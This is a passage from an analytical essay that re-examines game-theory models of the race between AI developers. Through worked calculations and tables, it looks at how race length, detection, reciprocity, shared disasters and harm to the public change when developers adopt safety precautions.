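[4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)] / [b(3s + 1)],

which is 0.53 for s = 1.1 and 0.71 for s = 2. Han and colleagues write that speed does not influence the zones of the long race, but this holds only for the boundary between what is better and worse for the group, and not for the spread of Always Safe.

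The cost of precautions matters far more in a long race than in a short one. In the long race, Always Safe needs a risk of 0.64 to spread, but would need only 0.18 if precautions were free. In the short race, making them free made almost no difference. A subsidy for safety work could therefore do much more in a long race.

An unsafe industry is also easier to convert to safety in a long race. At a setback risk of 0.9, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns 0.6 while they earn 0.2. With 100 developers and a selection strength of 0.1, safe behaviour has about a 4.6 per cent chance of spreading from that one developer to all the others, compared with one in 6,600 in the short race. Once the risk exceeds 0.7, a developer earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does.

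### How long is long enough?

To find the length at which Always Safe overtakes Always Unsafe, we have to put the prize back in. Always Safe risk-dominates when

B/2W + π(S,S) + π(S,U) > (1 − p_r) × [3sB/2W + π(U,S) + π(U,U)].

Take a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.1. The two round payoffs then add up to 1.84 for safe developers and 4.14 for unsafe ones. If x stands for half the prize per round, B/2W, the condition becomes

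x + 1.84 > 0.4 × (4.5x + 4.14)

x + 1.84 > 1.8x + 1.656

0.184 > 0.8x,

so x must be below 0.23. With a prize of 10,000, this means that W must exceed 10,000/0.46, or about 21,700 rounds.

At the crossover, the prize is worth 0.46 per round, roughly a ninth of the round benefit. The prize per round equals the round benefit in a race of 2,500 rounds, so a race can be several times longer than that and still favour unsafe developers. The crossover length is proportional to the prize, at about 2,170 rounds for a prize of 1,000 and 2.17 million for a prize of a million. A safe industry could therefore become unsafe again just because investors came to value supremacy more highly.

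The number of rounds after which Always Safe is favoured also depends strongly on the setback risk and on detection. The next table gives approximate values for a prize of 10,000.

| Setback risk | No detection | p_fo = 0.1 | p_fo = 0.2 | p_fo = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never | 39,100 | 4,300 |
| 0.6 | never | 21,700 | 7,400 | 2,300 |
| 0.7 | 6,300 | 2,900 | 1,900 | 900 |

"Never" means that Always Unsafe is favoured however long the race lasts, so a long race is not enough to make developers safe. It removes the advantage of arriving first, but an unsafe developer still takes a larger share of the market and saves the cost of precautions. Safety is favoured only if the risk of a setback or of detection outweighs both.

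Han and colleagues plot the share of time the population spends in each strategy, for races from 10 rounds to a million and a setback risk of 0.6. Unsafe developers dominate the short races, and the two safer strategies dominate the long ones. The change is gradual, with the crossover in the middle. With only the Always Safe and Always Unsafe strategies, a detection probability of 0.1 and the usual 100 developers, the fixation formula gives the following shares.

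| Rounds | Share of time all developers are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 22,000 | about 50% |
| 100,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% |

Even in the longest race, developers are unsafe more than a quarter of the time, because such small payoff differences barely affect imitation at a selection strength of 0.1. At a selection strength of 1, they would be safe more than 99.9 per cent of the time in a race of a million rounds, but the crossover would not move. The unsafe share falls earlier and further in the published plot than in this table because the plot includes Conditionally Safe developers.

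### Detection and the two thresholds

Detection does more to help safe developers compete than to reduce the income of an all-unsafe industry. Two unsafe developers lose combined income only when customers detect both in the same round, so a detection probability (p_fo) of 0.1 reduces that income by only 1 per cent. But when a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe developer gets the whole market each time its rival is detected. Its payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 2.4 × p_fo, while its rival's income falls from 2.4 to 2.4 × (1 − p_fo).

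As unsafe development becomes more likely to be detected, the minimum risk at which safety spreads falls much faster than the minimum risk at which safety is worthwhile.

| Detection probability | Safety is best for all above | Always Safe spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any risk |
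| 0.6 | 0.22 | any risk |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | any risk |

The two columns cross at a detection probability of about 0.175. Below that, unsafe behaviour spreads at some levels of risk where safety would be best. Above it, the dilemma reverses, and safety spreads at some levels of risk where unsafe behaviour would be best. The reversed dilemma disappears only when p_fo² exceeds 2c/b, here a detection probability above 0.71. Two unsafe developers then lose so many customers that safety is worth its cost even with no risk of a setback.

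For the two dilemmas, Han and colleagues recommend that regulators restrain risk-taking in the short race and encourage it in this part of the long race. They also find a reversed dilemma when detection is low and risk is intermediate, but it depends on Conditionally Safe developers.

### How a race can be too safe

When the detection probability is 0.5, a safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe opponent and 1.8 against an unsafe one, a total of 2.8. An unsafe developer's corresponding payoffs total 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7 even if setbacks never happen, so Always Safe is favoured at every level of risk. Yet when the setback risk p_r is below a third, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 × (1 − p_r) each per round, which is more than the 1 that two safe developers each earn.

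Developers who care only about their own income can spend too much on safety because a safe developer profits from its rival's exposure. For the industry as a whole, precautions cost each developer 1 per round. They prevent an average loss of 0.5 from rounds in which customers reject both products, and a further loss of 1.5 × p_r from setbacks. If the setback risk p_r is 0.25, the precautions save 0.875, which is less than they cost. But each developer also expects to pick up its rival's customers, and it counts that gain even though the rival loses the same amount.

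At this risk of 0.25, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which being safe is the selfish choice. Against an unsafe rival, a developer earns 1.8 by being safe and 1.125 by being unsafe. Against a safe rival, it earns 1 by being safe and 0.9 by being unsafe. Being safe therefore earns more whatever the rival does, but two safe developers get only 1 each, while two unsafe developers would get 1.125 each.

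Below a setback risk of one sixth, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At a risk of 0.1, for example, a developer facing a safe rival earns 1.08 by being unsafe and 1 by being safe, but facing an unsafe rival it earns 1.35 by being unsafe and 1.8 by being safe. In a large population, imitation would lead to a stable mixture in which roughly five developers in six are safe. The published frequencies can't show this mixture because their calculation assumes that switches to new strategies are very rare. Under that assumption, and with only the two unconditional strategies, all developers are safe about 86 per cent of the time.

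Excessive safety reduces developers' income moderately. At a setback risk of 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.5, they earn about 1.05 per round on average, compared with 1.36 if all were always unsafe. They lose a little over a fifth of their possible income, whereas in the short race they could lose two thirds to the dilemma.

Han and colleagues report that in long races welfare falls as detection rises if the setback risk is low to intermediate, and is highest at intermediate detection if the risk is high. In a calculation with only the two unconditional strategies, average income can fall abruptly. At a risk of 0.1, it is 1.81 without detection, 1.63 at a detection probability of 0.3, 1.41 at 0.4 and 1.05 at 0.5. At a risk of 0.6, it rises from 0.86 without detection to 1.00 at 0.3 and then stays level. The fall that Han and colleagues found when both risk and detection are high must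 therefore come from Conditionally Safe developers, who copy an unsafe rival and then lose their customers as the rival does.

On these figures, a regulator unsure of the risk would lose less by inspecting too little than by inspecting too much. But this comparison includes only developers' income, and a regulator would also care about people injured by an unsafe product.

The reversed dilemma also depends on customers forgetting an exposure after a single round, as they do in the basic model. Han and colleagues also analysed a version in which an exposed developer loses its market for many later rounds. This made no difference in the short race. In the long race, if the loss lasted for a substantial part of the remaining rounds, even a small chance of detection had the same effect as certain detection. An all-unsafe industry then earns next to nothing, so safety is best for developers at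 every level of risk and cannot be excessive. How long customers remember an exposure may therefore matter more than how often exposures occur. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) say that existing race models neglect, among other things, users' trust and markets in which several AI products coexist. Both omissions are more serious for a long race, where nearly all income comes from the market.

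Han, Pereira and Lenaerts wrote in The Conversation that "AI marathons" need regulation less urgently than "AI sprints", and that regulating them looked like stifling over-regulation. The thresholds support this only for some long races. For example, with a setback risk of 0.6 and no detection, Always Unsafe is favoured over Always Safe even in a race of a million rounds, although developers would earn more if all were safe. A regulator would need to know the race's length, risk and level of detection before concluding that a marathon needed regulation less urgently.

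Little later work has tested the claim. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied only short races. Cimpeanu and colleagues returned to races of a million rounds, with simulated developers who competed with and imitated only their neighbours in a network. When all developers had the same number of neighbours, the results resembled those for a fully mixed population. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour spread more readily where it was best for the group, so regulators had little need to encourage it. Unsafe behaviour also occasionally spread where safety would have been better.

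Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected developers permanently safe. A single one, 0.1 per cent of the population, was enough to make everyone safe in most runs, even at a setback risk of 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.6, where an all-unsafe industry would have earned about 15 per cent more. One very visible cautious company could therefore tip a long race towards safety, whether or not developers gain from it. The result depends on the simulation adding up each developer's earnings from all its races, which makes well-connected developers more likely to be imitated. When the simulation divided earnings by the number of connections, the networks behaved much like a mixed population.

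### Long races with several developers

In the short race, adding competitors made safety harder to sustain but did not change when it was best for the group. In the long race, it affects both how easily safety is sustained and when it is best. If all N developers are safe, each receives an equal share b/N of the market's value b per round and pays the full cost c of its own precautions, which leaves b/N − c. Safety can therefore be best only if b exceeds N × c. With the usual values of b = 4 and c = 1, four safe developers would break even in every round and five would lose money.

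Han and colleagues raise b to 6 for their figures with several developers. They also assume, to simplify the calculation, that inspection catches all unsafe developers in a round or none of them. Safety is then best for the group when

p_r > 1 − (b − Nc) / (b × (1 − p_fo)).

The table applies this condition and the matching one for the spread of Always Safe, with b = 6, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| Developers | No detection: safety is best above | No detection: Always Safe spreads above | p_fo = 0.5: safety is best above |
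|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | any risk |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 | any risk |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

With a detection probability of 0.5, Always Safe is favoured at any risk in all four rows. Under this simplified form of detection, the reversed dilemma is therefore absent with two or three developers, but with five it covers every setback risk up to 0.67. Five developers would then count as too safe even if ignoring precautions led to disaster more often than not.

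That result comes from dividing a fixed market among more and more companies without letting them merge, leave or raise prices. Companies that lost money on every safe round would probably do one of these things before accepting a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The condition b > N × c is more useful as a warning that competition in crowded markets can leave developers too little income to pay for precautions, even when the final prize is too distant to tempt them.

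## When can reciprocity keep developers safe?

Conditionally Safe developers play tit-for-tat, a form of reciprocity that is one of the best-known ways to sustain cooperation in other repeated games. In the model, it has almost no effect on how often developers act safely in a short race. It appears to have a large effect in a long race, but most of that comes from an assumption about who bears the risk of a setback.

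### Why answering in kind works in ordinary games

According to *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, Rapoport and Chammah briefly mentioned tit-for-tat in a 1965 book on students who played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The rule became famous later, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies to a computer tournament and tit-for-tat won.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* illustrates the game with sums of money. Two cooperators earn €3 each and two defectors €1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns €5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Suppose that after each round there is a probability ω of another. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which averages 5 − 4ω per round. The tit-for-tat player averages ω. Tit-for-tat therefore risk-dominates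 constant defection when

3 + ω > (5 − 4ω) + 1,

or when ω exceeds 0.6. The game needs to last only two and a half rounds on average. Unconditional cooperation never risk-dominates, however long the game lasts, because 3 + 0 is less than 5 + 1.

Retaliation works here because it removes most of the gain from defecting, while the retaliator loses little. In a game of ten rounds on average, the defector gets 1.4 per round instead of the 3 it could have had by cooperating, and the tit-for-tat player loses only the first round. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists four properties that Axelrod found in successful strategies: they never defect first, they retaliate, they forgive, and they are easy to understand. Conditionally Safe has all four, so if it fails in the AI race, the cause must be the game rather than the strategy.

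In a single round of the race without detection, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Game theorists call this structure Deadlock (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). A developer that retaliates cuts its rival's income from 2.4 to 2, still twice what the rival would earn if both stayed safe. Only the risk of a setback can make mutual retaliation worse than mutual safety.

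### Why retaliation fails in a short race

In a race of 100 rounds with the usual prize and no detection, a Conditionally Safe developer falls half a step behind an Always Unsafe one in the first round and never catches up to share the prize, so its retaliation affects only the rival's market income. Before accounting for the risk of a setback, an Always Unsafe developer earns about 152.4 per round against an Always Safe rival and 152.0 against a Conditionally Safe one. Against an Always Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe developer earns 2.0 per round, slightly more than the 0.6 an Always Safe developer earns. The Conditionally Safe developer would earn 51 against a safe rival.

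With these values, Always Safe spreads when the setback risk exceeds 0.775, and Conditionally Safe spreads when it exceeds 0.769. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) note in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that adding a conditional strategy to the short race does not make it safer, contrary to what models of reciprocity usually find. They turned instead to sanctions and rewards that can affect who wins by changing a developer's speed.

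### What the published model finds in a long race

In a race of a million rounds, losing the prize hardly matters. Retaliation cuts an Always Unsafe developer's income by a sixth, from about 2.42 to 2.02 per round, before accounting for the risk of a setback. In the published payoff matrix, a developer that retaliates against an Always Unsafe opponent earns about 2 per round, more than three times the 0.6 it would earn by staying safe.

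The table gives Han and colleagues' results for the share of time the population spends in each strategy. The setback risk is 0.4, and the results cover one low and one high probability of detection.

| Detection probability | Conditionally Safe | Always Safe | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 51% | 0% |

The fixation formula explains the first row. A lone Conditionally Safe developer has about a 5.8 per cent chance of taking over an unsafe population, compared with 0.13 per cent for an Always Safe one. Conditionally Safe populations also resist invasion better. A lone unsafe developer has a 0.3 per cent chance of taking over a Conditionally Safe population, compared with 3.2 per cent for an Always Safe population. Unsafe behaviour mostly returns after the population has drifted from Conditionally Safe to Always Safe, because nobody then retaliates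 when an unsafe developer appears.

When detection is very likely, copying an unsafe rival is a mistake. At a detection probability of 0.9, a developer that stays safe gains the customers its unsafe rival loses and earns 2.76 per round. A developer that copies the rival loses its own customers too and earns 0.38. Unsafe developers do so badly against both that they almost disappear.

Reciprocity also appears to shorten the race that safety needs. For a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.1, let x again stand for half the prize per round, B/2W. If we ignore the first round, Conditionally Safe risk-dominates Always Unsafe when

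x + 1 + 1.98 > 0.4 × (4.5x + 1.98 + 1.98)

1.396 > 0.8x,

so x must be below 1.745. The race then has to last about 2,900 rounds, compared with 21,700 for Always Safe.

But the published model also lets reciprocity spread where developers would earn more without it. With the prize left out, Conditionally Safe risk-dominates when

p_r > ½ × [1 − (b − 2c) / (b × (1 − p_fo²))],

which is exactly half the setback risk above which safety is best for the group. Without detection, reciprocators spread above a risk of 0.25, while all-safe is better than all-unsafe only above 0.50. Between the two lies the reversed dilemma at low detection, where Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. The first row of the table above is an example of it. Safe developers there earn about 1.0 per round, and an all-unsafe population would earn about 1.2.

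### Who bears the risk when a developer retaliates?

All these long-race results depend on the payoff matrix which, as described earlier, leaves out the setback risk from a Conditionally Safe developer's own unsafe rounds. The original article's rule would include that risk.

Later papers state the rule differently. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, the probability of a disaster grows with the number of times the winning team or teams ignored safety, and Han and colleagues use the same wording in their article on voluntary commitments. The matrix is consistent under this rule, because a Conditionally Safe developer always loses to an Always Unsafe one. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that in their version a retaliator stays half a step behind and never faces the risk, so losing on purpose is safer than winning when the risk is high enough.

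In the paper, the race lasts nine rounds on average and has a prize of 100. When the maximum setback risk is 0.9, a Conditionally Safe developer expects a total payoff of about 16.6 against an Always Unsafe rival, while the rival, which wins the race, expects 11.8. Two Always Unsafe developers expect 6.8 each. A developer therefore does better by matching an unsafe rival from half a step behind than by drawing level with it, and Conditionally Safe is the game's only equilibrium. If the Conditionally Safe developer bore the risk of its own unsafe rounds, its expected payoff would fall from 16.6 to about 3.3, and Always Unsafe would be an equilibrium too.

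The winner-only rule is reasonable if the disaster comes from deploying the finished system, because only the developer that finishes first can cause it. But an accident or scandal during development can also hit the developer that comes second. This kind of setback fits a long race much better, because developers in it live off the products they sell along the way. In a race of a million rounds, the retaliator works unsafely for some 667,000 rounds, just as its rival does. Yet under the winner-only rule, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of losing everything and the retaliator has none, because the retaliator lost half a step in the first round.

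### What is left when retaliators carry their own risk

The correction is simple to make. We multiply the retaliator's payoff against an Always Unsafe rival by (1 − p_r), which is very nearly its exact risk in a long race, and leave the rest of the published matrix alone. For a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.1, the condition becomes

x + 1 + 0.792 > 1.8x + 1.584,

so x must be below 0.26 and the race must last about 19,200 rounds. Nearly all of the apparent gain from reciprocity disappears. The next table repeats the calculation for other risks, with the same prize and detection probability.

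| Setback risk | Always Safe favoured after | Conditionally Safe, published matrix | Conditionally Safe, carrying its own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | never | 14,100 rounds | never |
| 0.5 | never | 6,300 | 625,000 |
| 0.6 | 21,700 | 2,900 | 19,200 |
| 0.7 | 2,900 | 1,000 | 4,300 |

In the last row, reciprocators need a longer race than developers who are always safe. At a setback risk of 0.6, a reciprocator that bears its own risk earns more against an unsafe rival than an always-safe developer does only if the detection probability is below about 8 per cent. Above that, it does better to stay safe and wait to gain the rival's customers if the rival is caught.

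Han and colleagues attribute the effect of Conditionally Safe developers to the threat that others may start behaving unsafely too, but this threat has only a small effect on the payoffs. In a race of a million rounds with a setback risk of 0.6 and no detection, replacing Always Safe with Conditionally Safe lowers the unsafe rival's payoff by 0.16 per round and, in the published matrix, raises the safe developer's own payoff by 1.4, so the threat accounts for about a tenth of the total improvement. If retaliators bear the risk of their own unsafe behaviour, their gain shrinks from 1.4 to 0.2, and deterrence and self-protection matter about equally.

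Even so, reciprocity remains useful in a long race, and in one respect the correction makes it work better. With the prize left out, Conditionally Safe now risk-dominates when

π(S,S) + (1 − p_r) × π(U,U) > 2 × (1 − p_r) × π(U,U),

which simplifies to π(S,S) > (1 − p_r) × π(U,U). This is exactly the condition for all-safe to be better than all-unsafe. The two coincide because a reciprocator and an unsafe developer behave alike after the first round, so their meetings favour neither, and only what each earns against its own kind is left to separate them.

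With the corrected matrix, reciprocators spread in a long race exactly when safety is better for developers. Without detection, they therefore spread at setback risks between 0.50 and 0.64, where safety is best but Always Safe does not spread. The reversed dilemma at low detection also disappears. At a setback risk of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, developers are unsafe about 73 per cent of the time under the corrected matrix, compared with 13 per cent under the published one, and being unsafe earns them more. The reversed dilemma at higher detection remains, because Always Safe developers profit when customers desert an unsafe rival.

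Han and colleagues derived the same algebra for a different purpose. In an appendix, they let an unsafe developer's disaster also destroy a fraction γ of its rival's payoff. They observe that when γ is 1, so that the rival loses everything too, the condition for Conditionally Safe to spread is the same as the condition for safety to be best. Without detection, the threshold for Conditionally Safe to spread rises from 0.25 at γ = 0 to 0.33 at γ = 0.5 and 0.50 at γ = 1. They present this as the effect of shared damage, which also harms Always Safe developers and raises their threshold from 0.64 to 0.74. But the multiplier is the same whether a Conditionally Safe developer loses its payoff through its rival's negligence or its own.

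The correction matters more when several developers compete. In the version for N developers, a Conditionally Safe developer works safely only if everyone in the group did so in the previous round. With the published payoffs and no detection, the long-race threshold for reciprocators is c/b for any group size, or 0.17 with a market of 6 and precautions costing 1. The risk above which safety is best for the group rises with its size, from 0.33 for two developers to 0.83 for five. A group of five would be "too safe" at every setback risk from 0.17 to 0.83. If retaliators carry their own risk, the two thresholds coincide for any number of developers, so this range disappears.

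### Rivals that cut corners only now and then

Han and colleagues test reciprocity against a rival that is unsafe in every round, but a rival that skips precautions only occasionally is harder to deter. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a strategy a "partner" if it never defects first and a player facing it earns most by cooperating fully. Conditionally Safe is not a partner in a long race, even when the setback risk is high.

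Fernández Domingos and Han added to the model a developer that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. When it meets a Conditionally Safe developer, the two take turns being unsafe. Without detection, each earns 2.4 and 0.6 in alternate rounds, or 1.5 on average, and runs half the maximum risk. At a setback risk of 0.6, each therefore has a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which leaves 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 per round, slightly more than the 1.0 each would earn if both stayed safe. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* gives the usual definition of the prisoner's dilemma, which excludes this possibility by requiring that players earn more from two rounds of mutual cooperation than from taking turns at exploitation. The race does not satisfy that requirement.

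A developer can profit against a reciprocator at any setback risk below 1 if it cuts corners rarely enough. It loses less from the reciprocator's one unsafe round in response than it gained from its own, and the model makes the added risk proportional to the number of unsafe rounds. For example, if a developer is unsafe in one round out of ten and its rival responds with an unsafe round each time, each earns 1.1 from the market and keeps it with probability 0.94, so its expected payoff is 1.03.

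A mistake has the same effect as a deliberate test. If one of two Conditionally Safe developers skips a precaution by accident, the other plays unsafe in the next round, and they take turns playing unsafe from then on. This is a well-known weakness of tit-for-tat, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in the early 1990s that more forgiving rules do better when players make errors. The race model leaves out such errors, although the later experiment found that people do react to a rival's unsafe choices.

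Retaliation protects the prize only when the rival cuts corners occasionally. Fernández Domingos and Han found that a single unsafe move at the start is enough to beat an Always Safe developer, because the offender can then work safely, stay half a step ahead and win with almost no risk. A Conditionally Safe developer responds with an unsafe move of its own and draws level in the next round, but it could not catch up if the rival kept cutting corners.

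## Which conclusions depend on the model's assumptions?

The results for reciprocity changed once retaliators bore the risk of their own unsafe rounds. We can test most of the model's other assumptions by changing one at a time and recalculating. Except where noted, the examples below keep the usual values, with a prize of 10,000 and no detection. The temptation to ignore safety in a short race remains after nearly every change. The advice to leave some races alone, or even to encourage risk-taking in them, depends much more on the assumptions.

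### Does arriving sooner make the prize bigger?

The short race has an innovation zone only because the model averages payoffs per round. This averaging makes half the prize worth 75 per round to an unsafe developer and 50 to a safe one.

Suppose developers care about their total earnings instead. In a race of 100 rounds, two safe developers each collect 5,000 from the prize and 100 from the market, after paying for precautions. Two unsafe developers each collect 5,000 and 133. The unsafe pair is better off only if the setback risk is below 0.65 per cent, and even that small range exists only because of market income. If only the prize counts, the safe pair is better off at any positive risk, and the innovation zone disappears.

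Safe behaviour would also spread a little more easily if the model used total payoffs instead of per-round averages. A safe developer's total is 5,100 against a safe rival and 40 against an unsafe one. Before accounting for setbacks, an unsafe developer's total is 10,160 against a safe rival and 5,133 against an unsafe one. Safety therefore risk-dominates above a setback risk of 0.66, compared with 0.78 under per-round averages. At almost any risk below 0.66, developers would neglect safety and earn less than if they had all been safe.

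Han and colleagues deliberately rewarded speed because they wanted to identify when skipping precautions would bring a larger benefit sooner. Earnings per round are also the right measure for a developer that starts another equally valuable race as soon as one ends, but they fit less well if a company wins supremacy once and then keeps it.

Economists more often discount later income at a constant rate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does this for two AI firms that plan ahead. If we apply a discount rate of 10 per cent a year to the race game, the setback risk above which all-safe is better depends on how many years the race takes. When a safe developer needs five years to finish, an unsafe one finishes 20 months sooner, which makes the prize worth 17 per cent more to it, and the threshold is about 0.15. When a safe developer needs one year, the threshold is only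 0.03. To get the original threshold of 0.33, developers would have to discount at 28 per cent a year in the five-year race and at almost 240 per cent in the one-year race.

Han, who co-wrote the original model, later worked with Fernández Domingos on a nine-round race that counts the prize as a total instead of averaging it. Two safe developers expect 59 each in this race, and two unsafe ones expect 68 each before setbacks, so it is better for both to be safe when the risk is above 0.13. The difference of 9 is the cost of precautions over nine rounds, and none of it comes from finishing early. If payoffs were averaged as in the original model, the same numbers would give a threshold of 0.37.

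### Harm to people outside the industry

Because the model's measure of welfare leaves out the public, a disaster counts only for what it costs the developer. To include the public, let a disaster also cause outside harm of E for every round the developer has worked. In the short race, two unsafe developers earn 77 each per round if nothing goes wrong, and two safe ones earn 51. All-safe is better when

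51 > (1 − p_r) × 77 − p_r × E,

which gives

p_r > 26 / (77 + E).

An unsafe race lasts 67 rounds, so an E of 100 means total harm of about two thirds of the prize, and an E of 1,000 means almost seven times the prize. The last column of the table shows what would happen if developers bore the harm themselves.

| Outside harm per round (E) | Safety is best for all above | Always Safe spreads above | Always Safe spreads above, if developers pay |
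|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

Harm to people outside the race changes which outcome is best but not which behaviour spreads, because developers copy rivals who earn more, and the harm doesn't reduce those earnings. When the harm is large, almost the whole innovation zone therefore becomes a dilemma zone. Making developers pay for the harm would shrink the dilemma zone, because safety would spread at lower levels of risk, while the level above which safety is best would stay the same. But a developer that loses everything in a setback can't pay, so the money would have to come from insurance or an advance deposit.

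The model also leaves out public benefits. Suppose a successful safe race brings outsiders ten times what it brings the developers, or 500 per round, and an unsafe one brings them 750 because it ends sooner. With an E of 1,000, the risk above which all-safe is better then rises from 0.02 to 0.15. To defend the innovation zone on grounds of public benefit, one has to argue that the benefits are large compared with the possible harm and that getting them a little earlier is very valuable.

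Han and colleagues mention consequences for society as a whole and write that spreading the repercussions more widely does not change their results, but their calculation spreads the damage only among the developers in the race. In their 2026 review, they call it an open question which institutions would best align firms' competitive goals with society's safety concerns. Fudenberg and Koh also count only lost profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took social losses into account.

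### Disasters that strike both developers

In the appendix on shared damage, an unsafe developer's disaster can also destroy some or all of its rival's earnings. This does not make developers more careful in the model.

In a short race, sharing the damage changes almost nothing. A safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so a disaster can destroy only its market income of 0.6 per round. Losing all of that income raises the risk above which Always Safe spreads only from 0.775 to 0.777.

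In a long race, most of the safe developer's payoff comes from market income, so sharing the damage hurts it, while the unsafe developer loses no more than before. The threshold for Always Safe to spread rises from 0.64 to 0.74, and the dilemma zone widens. Describing the results as unchanged is accurate for the short race, but in the long race only the general pattern stays the same.

The calculation also assumes that two unsafe developers together face the same risk as one. If each could separately cause a disaster that ruined both, two unsafe developers would keep their earnings with probability (1 − p_r)² instead of 1 − p_r. The next table compares the three cases, with damage shared in full.

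| Who loses in a disaster | Short race: safety is best above | Short race: Always Safe spreads above | Long race: safety is best above | Long race: Always Safe spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe developer | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Both, with one risk for the pair | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Both, with a separate risk from each unsafe developer | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

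With separate risks, safety becomes best at much lower levels of danger, but the level of danger needed for it to spread hardly falls. This is because an unsafe developer still gains from beating a safe one, and it faces the extra danger only when its rival is also unsafe.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result about shared disasters. In their model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed a safety standard that improves at a fixed pace, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and when the danger is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint works better than in the race game because a leading firm can lower the danger to itself by pausing, keeps earning while it pauses, and can resume at any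 time. In the race game, a developer that slows down gives up the prize and has no influence over the disaster its rival may cause.

### Is the danger in the race or in each round?

The setback risk applies to the race as a whole, however long it lasts. Han and colleagues compare a race of 100 rounds with one of a million, both at a risk of 0.6, so a single unsafe round is about 10,000 times less dangerous in the longer race. This would be reasonable if a longer race divided the same work into smaller steps, but if it meant more work of the same kind, the risk should build up with each round.

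A risk of 0.6 over the 67 rounds of an unsafe short race corresponds to a danger of about 1.4 per cent per round. At that constant rate, a developer who is always unsafe faces a risk of 0.84 in a race twice as long, and disaster is practically certain in a race of a few thousand rounds. Always Safe then spreads once the race exceeds about 160 rounds, whereas in the original version, without detection, it never spreads at a risk of 0.6. With a tenth of the danger per round, it spreads after about 1,500 rounds. Holding the danger per round constant strengthens the claim that long races favour safety, but for a new reason. Developers become careful because danger accumulates, even while the prize is still worth far more per round than the market.

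The model assumes that safe work never causes a setback. If safe work carried a 10 per cent risk of one, all-safe would be better in the short race only when the risk from unsafe work exceeded 40 per cent, up from 34 per cent. Safety would spread only when that risk exceeded 80 per cent, up from 78 per cent. When outside harm is large, whether all-safe is better depends on how much risk the precautions remove. With an E of 1,000 and a 10 per cent risk from safe work, all-safe is better once the risk from unsafe work exceeds about 12 per cent.

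The model also assumes that every race has the same average length W and that developers behave as though they knew it. Suppose instead that a few races last 100 rounds and all the others a million, and that developers compare average payoffs per round across races. With a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.1, Always Safe is then favoured only if fewer than about one race in 220 is short. So few short races can change the result because the prize adds 100 per round to a short race, while everything else in the model is worth a few units. The result also depends on averaging payoffs per round, because developers who compared total earnings would give the million-round races far more weight.

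The model also assumes a constant chance of another round, so a developer that has worked for 10,000 rounds expects as many more as it did at the start. Real developers would notice the finish approaching and might reconsider their strategy. The prize would matter more relative to the remaining market income, but a developer late in a long race would also have more accumulated earnings to lose. The model can't be used to determine which effect would be stronger, because none of its three strategies depends on how much of the race remains.

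### Cutting only a few corners

A developer that is always unsafe takes far more risk than it needs to beat a safe rival. In the nine-round race of Fernández Domingos and Han, a developer that is unsafe once and safe eight times finishes half a step ahead of a safe rival. If it avoids a setback, it wins the prize of 100 and earns 10.4 from the rounds. Even when the maximum setback risk is 90 per cent, one unsafe round in nine carries a risk of 10 per cent, so its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if it had stayed safe throughout.

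The same thing happens in the original short race. A developer that is unsafe in only two rounds gains a full step and finishes in 99 rounds instead of 100. If developers that are always unsafe face a setback risk of 0.9, this developer's risk is less than 2 per cent. It earns about 100 per round, while developers in an all-safe industry earn 51. Universal safety is therefore not an equilibrium at any level of risk, whereas in the two-strategy version it is an equilibrium when the setback risk is above 0.67.

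If developers could choose any number of unsafe rounds, each would do best by being unsafe slightly more often than its rival, because getting just ahead doubles the prize and adds little risk. This would continue until everyone was unsafe all the time. At a setback risk of 0.9, all developers would then earn 7.7 per round. The compliance zone would offer little protection against this, since a fully safe developer has only a tiny chance of converting an unsafe industry.

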